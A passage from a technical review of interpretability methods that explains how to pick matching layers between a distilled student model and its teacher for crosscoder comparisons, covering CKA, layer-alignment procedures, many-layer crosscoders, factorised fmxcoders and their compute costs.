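The rules differ most when one model is much deeper. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and Mistral-7B has 32, so matching by relative depth pairs layer 10 of Mistral-7B with layer 25 of Llama-3.1-70B. But in Wolfram and Schein's matrix, the early layers correspond almost one to one, so the better match is close to layer 10 of Llama-3.1-70B. Llama's middle layers correspond to far fewer layers in Mistral. The late layers all resemble one another, which makes the matrix's diagonal fainter there.

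Wolfram and Schein describe this pattern as typical, with the first 15 to 20 layers generally matching one to one. If the first 15 layers match, the remaining 17 layers of Mistral-7B must correspond to the remaining 65 of Llama-3.1-70B, or nearly four for each. Wolfram and Schein suggest that models of every size have to parse their input, while the middle layers do more abstract work that a small model can compress. A shallow student would then differ from a deep teacher mostly in the middle, where researchers usually train crosscoders. The index rule and the relative-depth rule disagree less for networks of 28 and 36 layers, where they are only four layers apart at the student's midpoint. Their 24 models include no Qwen model, so the study doesn't directly test any pair that Yu and colleagues used.

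The pattern also depends on the text. Film reviews produced much the same diagonal as web pages. When one model read English books and the other read German translations of them, the diagonal was weak. With random strings of characters, it disappeared. Early and late layers of different models all resembled one another, because in those layers strings were neighbours if their last few characters matched. The middle layers didn't group strings this way and were dissimilar between models.

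A comparison of Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version is closer to distillation. The two models matched at every depth on web text, but their later layers were much less similar on prompts designed to test instruction-following. A student that learned from a teacher's mathematical reasoning might likewise match the teacher well on news articles but poorly on mathematics, so the researcher should measure similarity on the kind of text that the crosscoder will process.

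Earlier studies had found similar diagonals in a few pairs of networks. Wolfram and Schein cite a 2020 study by Wu and colleagues that found one for BERT-base and BERT-large. They also cite *Towards Universality* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used SAEs to compare Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which processes text without attention. Layers at similar depths tended to be more similar in that pair too, so the pattern may extend beyond transformers, although both models are very small.

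### Linear CKA and effective depth

Many studies measure layer similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019. Suppose $X$ holds one network's activations on $n$ tokens, with one row per token, and $Y$ holds the other network's activations on the same tokens. Subtract the average row from each matrix, then compute $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. Entry $K_{ab}$ is the dot product of the activations at tokens $a$ and $b$, so it records how alike the first network makes those two tokens. Both $K$ and $L$ are $n \times n$, whatever the widths of the networks. Linear CKA is

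$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

where HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, is proportional to $\sum_{ab} K_{ab}L_{ab}$ for centred activations. CKA is therefore the cosine between the two tables of dot products. It is 1 if the tables are proportional, and it doesn't change if someone rotates a network's coordinates or multiplies all its activations by a constant.

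CKA is sensitive to outliers because it depends on all the dot products, and the largest count most, whereas nearest-neighbour scores depend only on which tokens are closest. Suppose both networks have an activation 100 times the usual length at the same token. The dot product of that activation with itself is 10,000 times the usual size and dominates both tables, so CKA is close to 1 even if the networks' other activations are unrelated. Leaving out the outlier tokens removes this problem, and so does rescaling every activation to length 1, as *Transferring Architecture as an Optimization Prior* (2026) does before computing the linear CKA it uses as a training objective.

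A single best layer is also hard to identify with CKA when many layers are nearly alike. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2021), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith used CKA to compare image classifiers of different width and depth, and found long blocks of consecutive layers with very similar representations in the larger networks. The representations inside these blocks were particular to each network, while those outside were often similar across networks. A layer chosen from such a block may therefore have no good counterpart in the other network.

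Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, turned a matrix of CKA scores into an estimate of effective depth. For each layer $j$ of one network, they took the five most similar layers of the other and averaged their positions, weighted by similarity:

$$a_j = \frac{\sum_{i\in I_j} S_{ij}\, i}{\sum_{i\in I_j} S_{ij}}$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the CKA score and $I_j$ is the set of five layers. If layers 10 to 14 scored 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the effective depth would be 12. Averaging makes the result less sensitive to noise than using only the highest-scoring layer, but it distorts the results for layers near the start and end of the network. Even between two identical networks, the five best matches for layer 1 would probably be layers 1 to 5, which would give it an effective depth of about 3.

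Cheng and colleagues used this index to compare two 30-layer language models. Both had 26.7 billion parameters and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. The baseline was a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of the MLPs in a layer. The other model, Engram-27B, had fewer of these MLPs and used the freed parameters for a large table of stored vectors. At layers 2 and 15, it looked up the last two or three tokens in this table and added the result to the residual stream.

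Layer 5 of Engram-27B matched approximately layer 12 of the baseline. Because the models have the same depth, matching layers by index, by relative depth or from the output would pair layer 5 with layer 5, missing the match by about seven layers. The researchers attribute the gap to ordinary models spending their early layers assembling familiar phrases. In an example they reproduce from earlier work, a model needed about six layers to get from "Wales" as a country to Diana, Princess of Wales. A lookup table can supply much of that at once. In a separate check, the researchers turned each layer's activation directly into a next-token prediction, and the early layers' predictions were closer to the final answer in Engram than in the baseline.

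The size of the shift may depend partly on the choice of text. Cheng and colleagues measured similarity only at the last token of named entities, where a phrase table should help most, so the gap might be smaller on ordinary tokens. Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Lngram*, found a smaller shift with a related design that looks up patterns in the activations instead of the tokens. Several of its middle layers matched baseline layers two or three deeper. With one of its 24 layers removed, the model still scored slightly higher on average than the 24-layer baseline across five benchmarks (52.1% against 51.5%), though it did worse on two of them.

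Neither study involved distillation, and most student and teacher networks have no lookup table. Still, matching layers by relative depth is a safer guess when both networks have the same basic design, as in the Qwen pairs, than when one of them does its early computation differently by design.

### Layers that published crosscoders used

Most published comparisons use the middle of both networks:

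| Work | Network | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen student and teacher | 14 of 28 in both | 0.50 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B student | 14 of 28 | 0.50 |
| | Qwen3-4B teacher | 18 of 36 | 0.50 |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken | GPT-OSS-20B | 12 of 24 | 0.50 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 16 of 36 | 0.44 |
| Ognev and colleagues | Four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters | Late layers | About 0.85 |

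Jiralerspong and Bricken call both of the layers they chose middle layers, but matching relative depth exactly would have paired layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B with layer 18 of the DeepSeek model. Relative depth also changes slightly depending on whether layers are counted from 0 or 1. Yu and colleagues count from 0, so their layer 14 is the fifteenth of 28 and their layer 18 is the nineteenth of 36. Counted from 1, the relative depths are 0.54 and 0.53, which still match closely. But someone who used these layer numbers in software that counts from 1 would read the wrong layers.

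Ognev and colleagues, whose SharedSAE dictionary covers four models, write that they fixed the depth once and didn't tune it. They also trained a second version at mid-depth (a relative depth of 0.50), using layer 14 of Qwen3-1.7B, layer 8 of Llama-3.2-1B, layer 8 of OLMo-2-1B and layer 13 of Gemma-3-1B. They then tested how well one model's feature strengths could rebuild another model's activations. On average, this explained 65.2% of the variance at mid-depth and 60.2% in the first version, which used late layers.

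The middle layers had no such advantage when the shared dictionary reconstructed each model's own activations. At either depth, it explained about 94% as much variance as separate SAEs trained on each model, so the middle layers weren't simply easier to fit. Late layers may be harder to translate because they prepare the next-token prediction, and these four models have different tokenizers. This is only a guess, and Wolfram and Schein found no drop in similarity at late layers.

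The comparison is limited to two depths and one group of small models, and it dates from an earlier stage of the project that used 800,000 text positions instead of the final 4 million. All four models moved from late to middle layers together, so the result favours middle layers over late ones, but the comparison did not test pairing an early layer in one network with a late layer in another.

### When distillation fixes the match

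Most kinds of distillation don't determine which teacher layer corresponds to which student layer, so Yu and colleagues had to choose the teacher's layer. The layers of their two copies of the student already matched, because each layer of the distilled student started as the same layer of the original.

Hidden-state matching is different. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, studied the FitNets version of it in image classifiers. A learned map $r$ converts the student's activation $f_s$ to the teacher's width, and training reduces the distance to the teacher's activation $f_t$:

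$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{Hint}} = \tfrac12\,\lVert f_t - r(f_s)\rVert^2$$

The layers in this loss are the obvious ones to give a crosscoder, but we can infer much less from the loss about the layers it doesn't include. Ojha and colleagues used a teacher that had learned to ignore changes in an image's colour, and tested whether the student would ignore them too. Matching a middle layer, the usual choice, passed on little of this ability, while matching deeper layers passed on more. The researchers suggest that a student matched to its teacher only at a middle layer can still work differently in later layers.

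*Transferring Architecture as an Optimization Prior* is a recent example without a learned map. It trains a target network to minimise $-\log \mathrm{CKA}$ between its representations and those of a guide network, including when the two differ in depth. CKA can compare layers of different widths directly. But if training has raised the CKA of a layer pair, a high value is no longer independent evidence that the pair is a good choice, and the researcher should check the pair with another measure.

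Distillation can also make a student's layers more like its teacher's without matching them directly. *Cross-Architecture Distillation Made Simple with Redundancy Suppression* (2025) used only the final embeddings of image networks in its loss, yet teacher–student similarity rose at middle and deep layers. At shallow layers, the results were mixed for one of its two network pairs. Researchers comparing a distilled student with its teacher therefore need to measure which layers, if any, have become similar.

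Other students start with some of the teacher's own layers. The classic case is DistilBERT, from 2019, whose six layers started as copies of every second layer of the 12-layer BERT. More recently, Meta made Llama-3.2-1B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B and then training the smaller model partly on the outputs of larger Llama models. For such a student, the list of layers kept from the teacher gives a first guess at which layers correspond, but further training can change what each layer does. Wolfram and Schein's collection includes both Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, so not every diagonal in their study comes from networks with separate origins.

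### A procedure for picking a pair

For an ordinary student and teacher, matching layers by relative depth is a sensible default, and checking it takes little storage. Recording one activation per layer for each of 2,048 texts takes about 0.6 gigabytes for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B together, while the activations for training a crosscoder take terabytes.

1. **Look up how the student was made.** If training tied certain layers together, or the student inherited layers from its teacher, write down those pairs as candidates. Add the pair at equal relative depth.

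2. **Record activations from every layer of both networks.** Use a few thousand passages from the same mix of text that the crosscoder will read, and sample tokens from throughout the passages, because the crosscoder will train on more than last tokens. Leave out the first token and any other extreme outliers. Middle layers can need this even where late layers don't: Ognev and colleagues found a few outliers at the middle layer of Qwen3-1.7B but none at their late layers.

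3. **Compute the whole similarity matrix.** Do it once with nearest neighbours and once with CKA. A clear diagonal is better evidence than a single high score, since the random strings produced high scores with no diagonal at all. Also compare the teacher's layers with one another. If layers 16 to 20 are nearly identical, the choice among them hardly matters.

4. **Find the best match that keeps the layers in order.** The highest score for each layer can jump back and forth, pairing layer 13 with layer 20 and layer 14 with layer 17. *Training-Free Cross-Architecture Merging for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) prevents this with dynamic programming, which builds the best path through the matrix one step at a time:

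$$B_{i,j} = S_{ij} + \max\{\,B_{i-1,\,j-1},\;\; B_{i-1,\,j} - p_{ij},\;\; B_{i,\,j-1} - p_{ij}\,\}$$

Here $B_{i,j}$ is the score of the best path up to layers $i$ and $j$. The full path runs from the inputs of both networks to their last layers. The first option moves forward one layer in both networks, and the others move forward in only one. Moving forward in only one incurs a penalty, $p_{ij} = \gamma\,|i/L_A - j/L_B|$, which grows with the difference in relative depth. $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the networks' depths, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty's strength. Because the penalty favours the relative-depth rule, it helps to try several values of $\gamma$, including small ones. A match that appears only when $\gamma$ is large is not evidence for the rule.

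5. **Choose the student's layer, then read off the teacher's.** Start near the middle unless the question concerns something that happens early or late, such as parsing or the choice of the next token. Repeat the measurement on a second sample of text. If the measured match is within a layer or two of equal relative depth and scores about the same, use equal relative depth, which makes the result easier to compare with published work.

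6. **If the candidates disagree clearly, train a crosscoder on each.** Two or three runs are affordable where a thousand are not. Treat a feature as exclusive to one network only if it stays exclusive across the plausible pairs. Fitting a linear map between the candidate layers (model stitching) gives another check.

A published comparison should include both layer numbers, whether they start from 0 or 1, and the similarity matrix with the scores of the pairs not chosen. Readers can then see whether the chosen pair was clearly the best or one of several that would have done equally well.

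## Crosscoders that read many layers of both networks

A researcher can give the crosscoder every layer of both networks, instead of choosing one pair of layers, and see where each feature appears. A 28-layer student and a 36-layer teacher have 64 activation spaces in total, so each feature has 64 decoder vectors.

### Locating a feature by its decoder norms

The lengths of those 64 vectors show how strongly the feature appears at each layer of the two networks. Suppose one feature's decoder vectors are longest at layer 8 of the student and layer 9 of the teacher, while another's are longest at layers 16 and 24. A crosscoder that covers all the layers can describe both features, but no single pair of layers would suit both. A researcher can map the student's layers to the teacher's by taking all the features that peak at a given student layer and finding where they peak in the teacher. The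 map could be nonlinear, matching the early layers one to one and stretching in the middle, which is the pattern Wolfram and Schein found with their similarity scores.

Unequal depth causes the same kind of imbalance as unequal width. Even if the researcher normalises every layer, the 36-layer teacher accounts for 36 of the 64 terms in the loss, or 56%. If a feature's decoder vectors were equally long in all 64 spaces, the teacher's share would also be 0.56, and the feature would seem to belong slightly more to the teacher. Dividing each network's terms by its number of layers corrects both the loss and the share.

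Lindsey and colleagues call a crosscoder acausal if it reads and reconstructs all its layers at once, because a feature's strength can then depend on layers that come after one it helps to reconstruct. Suppose a network detects by layer 12 that a remark is sarcastic, but phrases that often go with sarcasm, such as "oh, great", are already visible at layer 2. A short decoder vector for the sarcasm feature at layer 2 would reduce the reconstruction error there, even though the network hasn't yet detected the sarcasm. A long decoder vector therefore means that the layer's activation varies with the feature, but not necessarily that the network has computed the feature by that layer.

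### Eighteen layers of one network

Lindsey and colleagues first tested the idea on a single network. They trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 SAEs, one per layer, using the same sparsity coefficient. For each compute budget, they varied the number of features and the number of training steps and kept the best combination.

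A crosscoder feature takes a lot of compute to train because it has an encoder vector and a decoder vector at every layer. Training a crosscoder with $F$ features takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with $F$ features each. If the 18 SAEs instead have $F$ features in total, training them takes 1/18 as much compute as training the crosscoder, so the crosscoder has to get much more out of each feature to be competitive.

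The crosscoder came fairly close to matching the separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, it had a much lower loss, but at large compute budgets it needed about twice the compute to reach the same loss. This loss penalizes a feature separately for every layer in which it has a decoder vector, so it measures how concisely the features describe each layer on its own. When the researchers instead counted the distinct features active across the whole network, the crosscoder did far better, because a persistent feature can appear in up to 18 of the separate SAEs. The whole-network count is more relevant to comparing two networks, where the aim is to list each feature once.

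The researchers then plotted the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen features. Most peaked at one layer and weakened on either side. Some weakened abruptly, but many weakened gradually and kept a substantial norm through most or all of the network. The peaks are encouraging for alignment because they give each feature a position, but a broad peak gives only an approximate one. If a feature is almost equally strong from layer 8 to layer 14, we can't use it to determine which of those layers matches a given layer in another network.

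The features' directions were less stable. A typical feature's decoder vectors were more similar across layers than expected by chance, but they drifted substantially, even between layers where the norm stayed large. One feature persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly. If the residual stream simply carried features forward, their directions would stay the same.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest an explanation with a smaller experiment in the same note, in which they trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP and on the output that the MLP added to it. Many features had long decoder vectors in both places, but the directions of the two vectors were only weakly correlated. The MLP seems to pass these features on in a different direction without changing their meaning. A method that identified features by direction would count such a feature more than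 once, even within a single network.

These results don't show whether several layers build a feature together. If a feature's norm grows over three layers, all three might be building it, or one might write it and the next two amplify it. The researchers say that distinguishing these cases would probably require analyzing the network's circuits. They also judged the features to be about as interpretable as those of an SAE, but only from informal inspection.

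### Limiting what each feature reads

An acausal crosscoder is the simplest design. Several others restrict which layers a feature reads or reconstructs, either to save compute or to respect the order in which a network works:

| Variant | Each feature reads | Each feature reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | Every layer | Every layer |
| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones |
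| Strictly causal (cross-layer transcoder) | The residual stream at one layer | The MLP outputs from that layer onwards |
| Locally masked | A window of $K$ layers | The same window |

In a weakly causal crosscoder, a feature's strength can't depend on anything the network does later. This removes the problem in the sarcasm example, since a feature that reads layer 12 has no decoder vector at layer 2. Each feature is also smaller. In an 18-layer network, an acausal feature has 36 vectors. A weakly causal feature has one encoder vector and, if the features' reading layers are evenly spread, an average of 9.5 decoder vectors, so it is about 3.4 times smaller. But Lindsey and colleagues found that this design needed a dictionary 3 to 4 times larger to match the acausal one, which mostly offsets the smaller features. It was slightly more compute-efficient than the acausal crosscoder and slightly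 less so than separate SAEs. They thought that faster code for sparse decoders might let it overtake the SAEs.

Causal designs depend on the order of layers, which exists within each network but not between two networks. Layer 10 of the student is neither before nor after layer 12 of the teacher, because neither feeds into the other. Each feature could read one layer from each network, but then the researcher has to choose a layer pair for every feature. Alternatively, each feature could read a single layer of one network and reconstruct the later layers of that network and all the layers of the other. A feature that reads student layer 10 would then show what we can predict about the teacher from that layer, but this relationship is a correlation between the networks, not a step in either one's computation.

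Cross-layer transcoders are the most useful variant for studying how a network computes something, since they predict each MLP's output from the activations before it. In principle, they could reveal that a student reaches the same feature as its teacher by a shorter route. But they leave out the computation in the attention modules, which Lindsey and colleagues proposed to handle separately. They are also very large, because every feature needs a decoder for each later layer. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training them, gives a total of 27.4 billion weights for Llama-3.2-1B, over 20 times the size of the model itself, with 98,304 features at each of 16 layers. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses a related method to compare the MLPs at every layer, but only between a model and its own fine-tuned version, where the layers already match.

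Lindsey and colleagues varied the window of the locally masked crosscoder from one layer, which is equivalent to separate SAEs, up to the whole network. The loss changed fairly steadily with window size, and no size gave most of the benefit for a small part of the compute. A windowed crosscoder did about as well as a smaller acausal crosscoder that took the same compute to train. Across two networks, a window also has to cover a range of layers in each, such as layers 12 to 16 of the student and 15 to 21 of the teacher. If a feature's counterpart lies outside that range, the crosscoder can't find it. The acausal design is therefore the natural choice when the researcher doesn't know which layers match.

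### Three models of increasing size

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size, to find out how much structure the models share and which layers correspond. Each feature had a decoder vector for each of the 30 layers, and the researchers recorded the norm of each vector.

They summarised these profiles with nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF). Let $V$ be a matrix with one row per feature and 30 columns of decoder norms. NMF looks for two smaller matrices, with no negative entries, whose product is close to $V$:

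$$V \approx AH, \qquad A \ge 0,\; H \ge 0$$

With four components, $H$ has four rows, each a typical profile over the 30 spaces. Each row of $A$ contains four loadings, which give the amount of each component in one feature's profile. Because no entry of $A$ or $H$ is negative, components cannot cancel each other, so each one tends to be a recognisable part of a profile.

A made-up example with two models and three depths shows how this works. Suppose the four components are "early layers of both models", "middle of the small model", "middle of the large model" and "late layers of both models". Each norm in the table is then a sum of loadings:

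| Feature | Small: early | Small: middle | Small: late | Large: early | Large: middle | Large: late | Loadings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 early |
| French | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 small middle, 0.5 large middle |
| Legal reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 large middle, 0.4 late |
| Rhyme | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 small middle |

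In the real experiment, the four components divided up the layers roughly like this:

| | Smallest model | Second model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | A | A | A |
| Middle layers | B | C | C |
| Late layers | D | D | D |

The early layers of all three models shared one component, and the late layers shared another. The middle layers of the two larger models shared a third, while the smallest model's middle layers had a separate one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that qualitatively new representations appear in the middle layers as models grow.

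The components for the early and late layers are good evidence that the approach can work. The crosscoder wasn't given the correspondence between the early layers of the two models, but its features grouped those layers together anyway. The match is coarse because each component covers several layers, so it can't show whether layer 14 of a student matches layer 18 or layer 22 of its teacher. The individual features' profiles might show this, but the note doesn't report that analysis.

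The separate component for the smallest model is harder to interpret. That model's middle layers may still share features with those of the other models, because a feature like French in the made-up example can load on both middle components. The researchers also chose the number of components, and the middle layers might have merged if they had used three, or some other group might have split if they had used five. NMF can give different results from different starting points, and the sparsity penalty in these experiments encourages features that belong to only some of the spaces.

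Lindsey and colleagues describe the analysis as very preliminary and give no estimate of error, so we can't tell from the result how different the smallest model's middle layers are, or whether another three models would show the same split. It is still a reasonable hypothesis, and it fits Wolfram and Schein's finding that models of different depth correspond least closely in the middle. Anyone repeating the experiment could check the result's stability without training another crosscoder, by rerunning the NMF with different numbers of components, different starting points and random subsets of the features. Training a second crosscoder with a new random seed would be a stronger check but would take more compute.

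No later crosscoder appears to have been trained on all the layers of two networks with different widths and depths. Yu and colleagues, Jiralerspong and Bricken, and Ognev and colleagues all take one layer from each network. So do Kim, Mun and Han (2026) in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, which connects five language models through a shared activation space. Since the 2024 note, researchers have generally trained many-layer crosscoders within one network or between versions of the same network.

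### The cost of reading every layer

Cost is one likely reason. If two networks have $L_1$ and $L_2$ layers and widths $d_1$ and $d_2$, an acausal crosscoder with $D$ features has

$$2D\,(L_1 d_1 + L_2 d_2)$$

weights, apart from biases. For two 28-layer networks with widths of 1536 and 3584 and a dictionary of 32,768 features, this gives

$$2 \times 32{,}768 \times 28 \times (1536 + 3584) \approx 9.4 \text{ billion}$$

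which is 28 times as many as for one layer pair, and roughly as many as the two language models have themselves. The 28-layer and 36-layer Qwen3 models, with widths of 2048 and 2560, would need about 9.8 billion.

Training in 32-bit precision would need about 150 gigabytes of memory, so a researcher would have to split the crosscoder between at least two 80-gigabyte processors. Saving all the activations for 400 million tokens would take about 115 terabytes, compared with 4 terabytes for one layer pair. Running the two networks during training and discarding each batch of activations after use would be more practical. The added computation is limited because one pass through a network produces the activations of all its layers.

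In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained a crosscoder variant with about 0.6 billion weights on eight layers of Gemma2-2B. Training on 500 million tokens took about 42 hours on one Nvidia H100. If training time grows in proportion to both weights and tokens, 9.4 billion weights and 400 million tokens would take roughly three weeks of H100 time. That is a long time for one dictionary, but training a separate crosscoder on each of the 784 possible layer pairs would take 28 times as long.

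The dictionary might also have to grow. The 50 features active on a token would have to reconstruct 143,360 numbers instead of 5,120. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the crosscoder shouldn't need 28 times as many active features, but it would probably need more than 50.

Reading ten layers from each network, as Lindsey and colleagues did, would reduce the weights to about 3.4 billion, and training would then need about 54 gigabytes, not counting the data. In a 28-layer network, the chosen layers would be three apart, which is close enough to locate most peaks to within a layer or two. A researcher could use this crosscoder to find which layers correspond, then train a much smaller one on the best pair. It would be wise to train the first crosscoder more than once, because this method relies on the lengths of the decoder vectors, and *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper*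 reports that training cross-layer crosscoders was quite sensitive to the initial lengths.

### Factorised weights and masked layers

Demou and colleagues found a different problem with crosscoders that read many layers. A feature's decoder norms may spread across the whole network while its strength depends on only one or two layers. To measure this, they set the crosscoder's input from one layer to zero and recorded how much the feature's strength changed. If $S_i^\ell$ is the average relative change in feature $i$ when layer $\ell$ is missing, its functional coherence is

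$$c_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}$$

The coherence is 1 if the feature depends on a single layer and $L$ if it depends equally on all $L$ layers. For example, if removing four layers one at a time changes the strength by 80%, 40%, 20% and 20%, and removing any other layer changes nothing, the coherence is 160/80 = 2. The norm coherence uses the same formula with decoder norms in place of $S_i^\ell$.

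The features of a standard crosscoder on eight layers of Pythia-410M had an average norm coherence above 7 but an average functional coherence of about 2. A researcher looking at the decoder norms would conclude that the features span all eight layers, even though the encoder mostly uses two.

This isn't necessarily a fault within one network. If a feature persists through the residual stream, the encoder can read it wherever it is clearest, and the decoder norms will still correctly show the other layers where it helps. It is a more serious concern between networks. A feature's activation could depend entirely on the teacher, and the feature could still have long decoder vectors in the student because the student's activations happen to vary with it. It would look shared even though the encoder never read it from the student. Zeroing all of one network's layers and measuring the change in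 each feature's activation would expose such features.

Demou and colleagues argue that nothing in a standard crosscoder ties a feature's vectors at different layers together, and nothing discourages it from relying on one layer. Their alternative, the fmxcoder, changes both. It first stacks the encoder matrices of all the layers into a three-dimensional array $E$, indexed by coordinate $j$, feature $i$ and layer $\ell$, and builds the array from smaller pieces. The simpler of their two versions is

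$$E_{ji\ell} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} W_{jr}\, U_{ir}\, V_{\ell r}$$

Each of the $R$ terms combines a direction in the activation space (a column of $W$) with a pattern over layers (a column of $V$). $U$ records how much each feature uses each term. A feature's vectors at different layers are therefore combinations of the same $R$ directions, and a training step that improves one layer also affects the others. The decoder has a separate factorisation of the same form. The paper's main results use the tensor ring version, which replaces these products of single numbers with products of small matrices, so the same layer pattern can act differently on different features.

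The fmxcoder also masks layers at random. For each token, training sets each layer's input to zero with 5% probability, independently of the others, but still requires the crosscoder to reconstruct every layer. With eight layers, about a third of tokens have at least one layer masked. A feature that reads several layers can stay active when one of them is masked, but a feature that reads only the masked layer disappears, which raises the loss.

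The researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on eight middle layers of each of four models. They matched the fmxcoders to the standard crosscoders in number of weights, so any gains didn't come from a bigger dictionary. To test the features, they used six classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or a person's profession. For each task they picked the single feature that best separated the classes, then measured its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of cases it finds. The averages, out of 100, were:

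| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorised only | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Both kinds of fmxcoder also had roughly 25 to 50% lower squared reconstruction error than the standard crosscoder. On Gemma2-2B, however, they reconstructed the activations less accurately than separate SAEs did.

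Functional coherence roughly doubled, to about 4 on Pythia-410M, but only when factorisation and masking were combined. The best F1 scores came from the factorised version without masking, whose coherence was still about 2. The F1 gain of 10 to 30 points and the doubled coherence therefore came from different versions. Factorisation also improved the features a great deal without making them read more layers, which casts doubt on the idea that standard crosscoders have poor features because each one reads too few layers.

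Masking may still help find more abstract features. Demou and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each feature's top tokens shared a meaning or only a surface pattern, such as being digits. On Gemma2-2B, the masked fmxcoder had 3,319 features with a shared meaning, compared with 405 in the standard crosscoder. On Pythia-410M, the counts were 1,324 and 128, but the number of surface features also nearly tripled. The researchers warn that GPT-4o-mini doesn't always make this distinction reliably. They didn't run this test on an unmasked fmxcoder, so the results don't separate the effect of masking from that of factorisation, and each result comes from a single training run.

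### What unequal widths would change

Demou and colleagues built fmxcoders for the layers of one network, which all have the same width. Encoder matrices for a 1536-wide student and a 3584-wide teacher have different shapes, so they won't stack into one array. Padding the student's activations with zeros to width 3584 would make the shapes match but would tie together unrelated coordinates of the two networks.

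A better option would be to give each network its own directions and share the rest. With $n$ standing for the network, the encoder would become

$$E^{n}_{ji\ell} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} W^{n}_{jr}\, U_{ir}\, V^{n}_{\ell r}$$

The student's $W$ would have 1536 rows and the teacher's 3584, but they would share $U$. A feature would be the same combination of terms in both networks, but a term's direction and layer pattern would be specific to each network. The encoder and decoder would each need $R(d_1 + d_2 + D + L_1 + L_2)$ weights. With $R$ = 16,000, close to the value used for Gemma2-2B, the total for the two 28-layer networks would be about 1.2 billion, roughly an eighth of the standard crosscoder's 9.4 billion.

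Nobody seems to have tested this, and compression on that scale increases error. When Demou and colleagues cut an fmxcoder for Pythia-410M to an eighth of its usual number of weights, the squared error rose by about 40% with the simpler factorisation and more than doubled with the tensor ring. Sharing $U$ also relies on features combining in similar ways in both networks. If they don't, the factorisation could force unrelated features together or reconstruct one network badly.

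We can also map both networks' activations to a common width before the crosscoder reads them. Kim and colleagues connect their language models this way, with learned maps into and out of a shared space of 3,072 dimensions. After mapping into this space and back, four of the models kept about 99% of the variance in their normalised activations, but OLMo-2-7B, which is 4,096 wide, kept only 77%. The researchers think this is probably because the model is wider than the shared space. For a student and teacher, the common width should therefore be at least the teacher's.

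The masking would also have to change. Hiding single layers at random encourages a feature to read several layers, but those layers could all be in the teacher. Training would sometimes have to hide all of one network's layers to encourage features that the encoder can find in either network. Ognev and colleagues use a similar technique in their single-layer dictionary, where half the time the activations of one randomly chosen model determine which features are active for all four.

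## What goes wrong when no layers correspond

A crosscoder that reads one layer of each network can only compare what those two layers represent. If a teacher feature has no counterpart at the chosen student layer, the student may lack it or represent it elsewhere. A feature can also look shared when the student has no real counterpart.

Both errors come from the way a decoder vector gets its length. Once the encoder has set the feature strengths, the best decoder is an ordinary least-squares regression of the student's activations $a$ on those strengths. For a single feature that is either on ($f=1$) or off ($f=0$), the student's decoder vector is

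$$w = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,a)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid f=1] - \mathbb{E}[a \mid f=0]$$

This vector is the student's average activation on tokens where the feature is on, minus its average on the other tokens. The feature's activation strengths can come entirely from the teacher. The vector is long if the two averages are far apart for any reason, and it is zero if they are equal.

### Four reasons a feature can look exclusive to the teacher

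The student may lack the feature. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) describes a clear case, although it measures outputs, not features. Four student models each trained for three epochs on 20,000 synthetic prompts. The share of exactly correct student answers rose from near zero to above 95% when the teacher had a new skill, but stayed below about 30% when the teacher knew facts that the students had never seen. The remaining errors were mostly at digits that depended on such a fact, where the teacher was confident and the student spread its probability over several candidates. These models would make a good test for crosscoders, because a feature that carries one of those facts should look exclusive to the teacher whichever student layer the crosscoder uses.

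The student may have the feature at another layer. The decoder vector is then close to zero at the chosen layer and long elsewhere.

The student may also divide the work differently among its layers. Suppose the teacher forms a feature for a person's name at layer 16, one for "politician" at layer 17 and one for "French" at layer 18, while the student forms all three at layer 14. If the researcher pairs student layer 14 with teacher layer 16, the politician and French features look exclusive to the student. If the researcher pairs it with teacher layer 18, all three look shared, as long as the teacher still carries the first two. If the teacher has overwritten one of them by then, no single teacher layer matches the student's. The student might also get from the name to "French" without the politician step. It would then lack the teacher's politician feature but could still identify the person's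 nationality.

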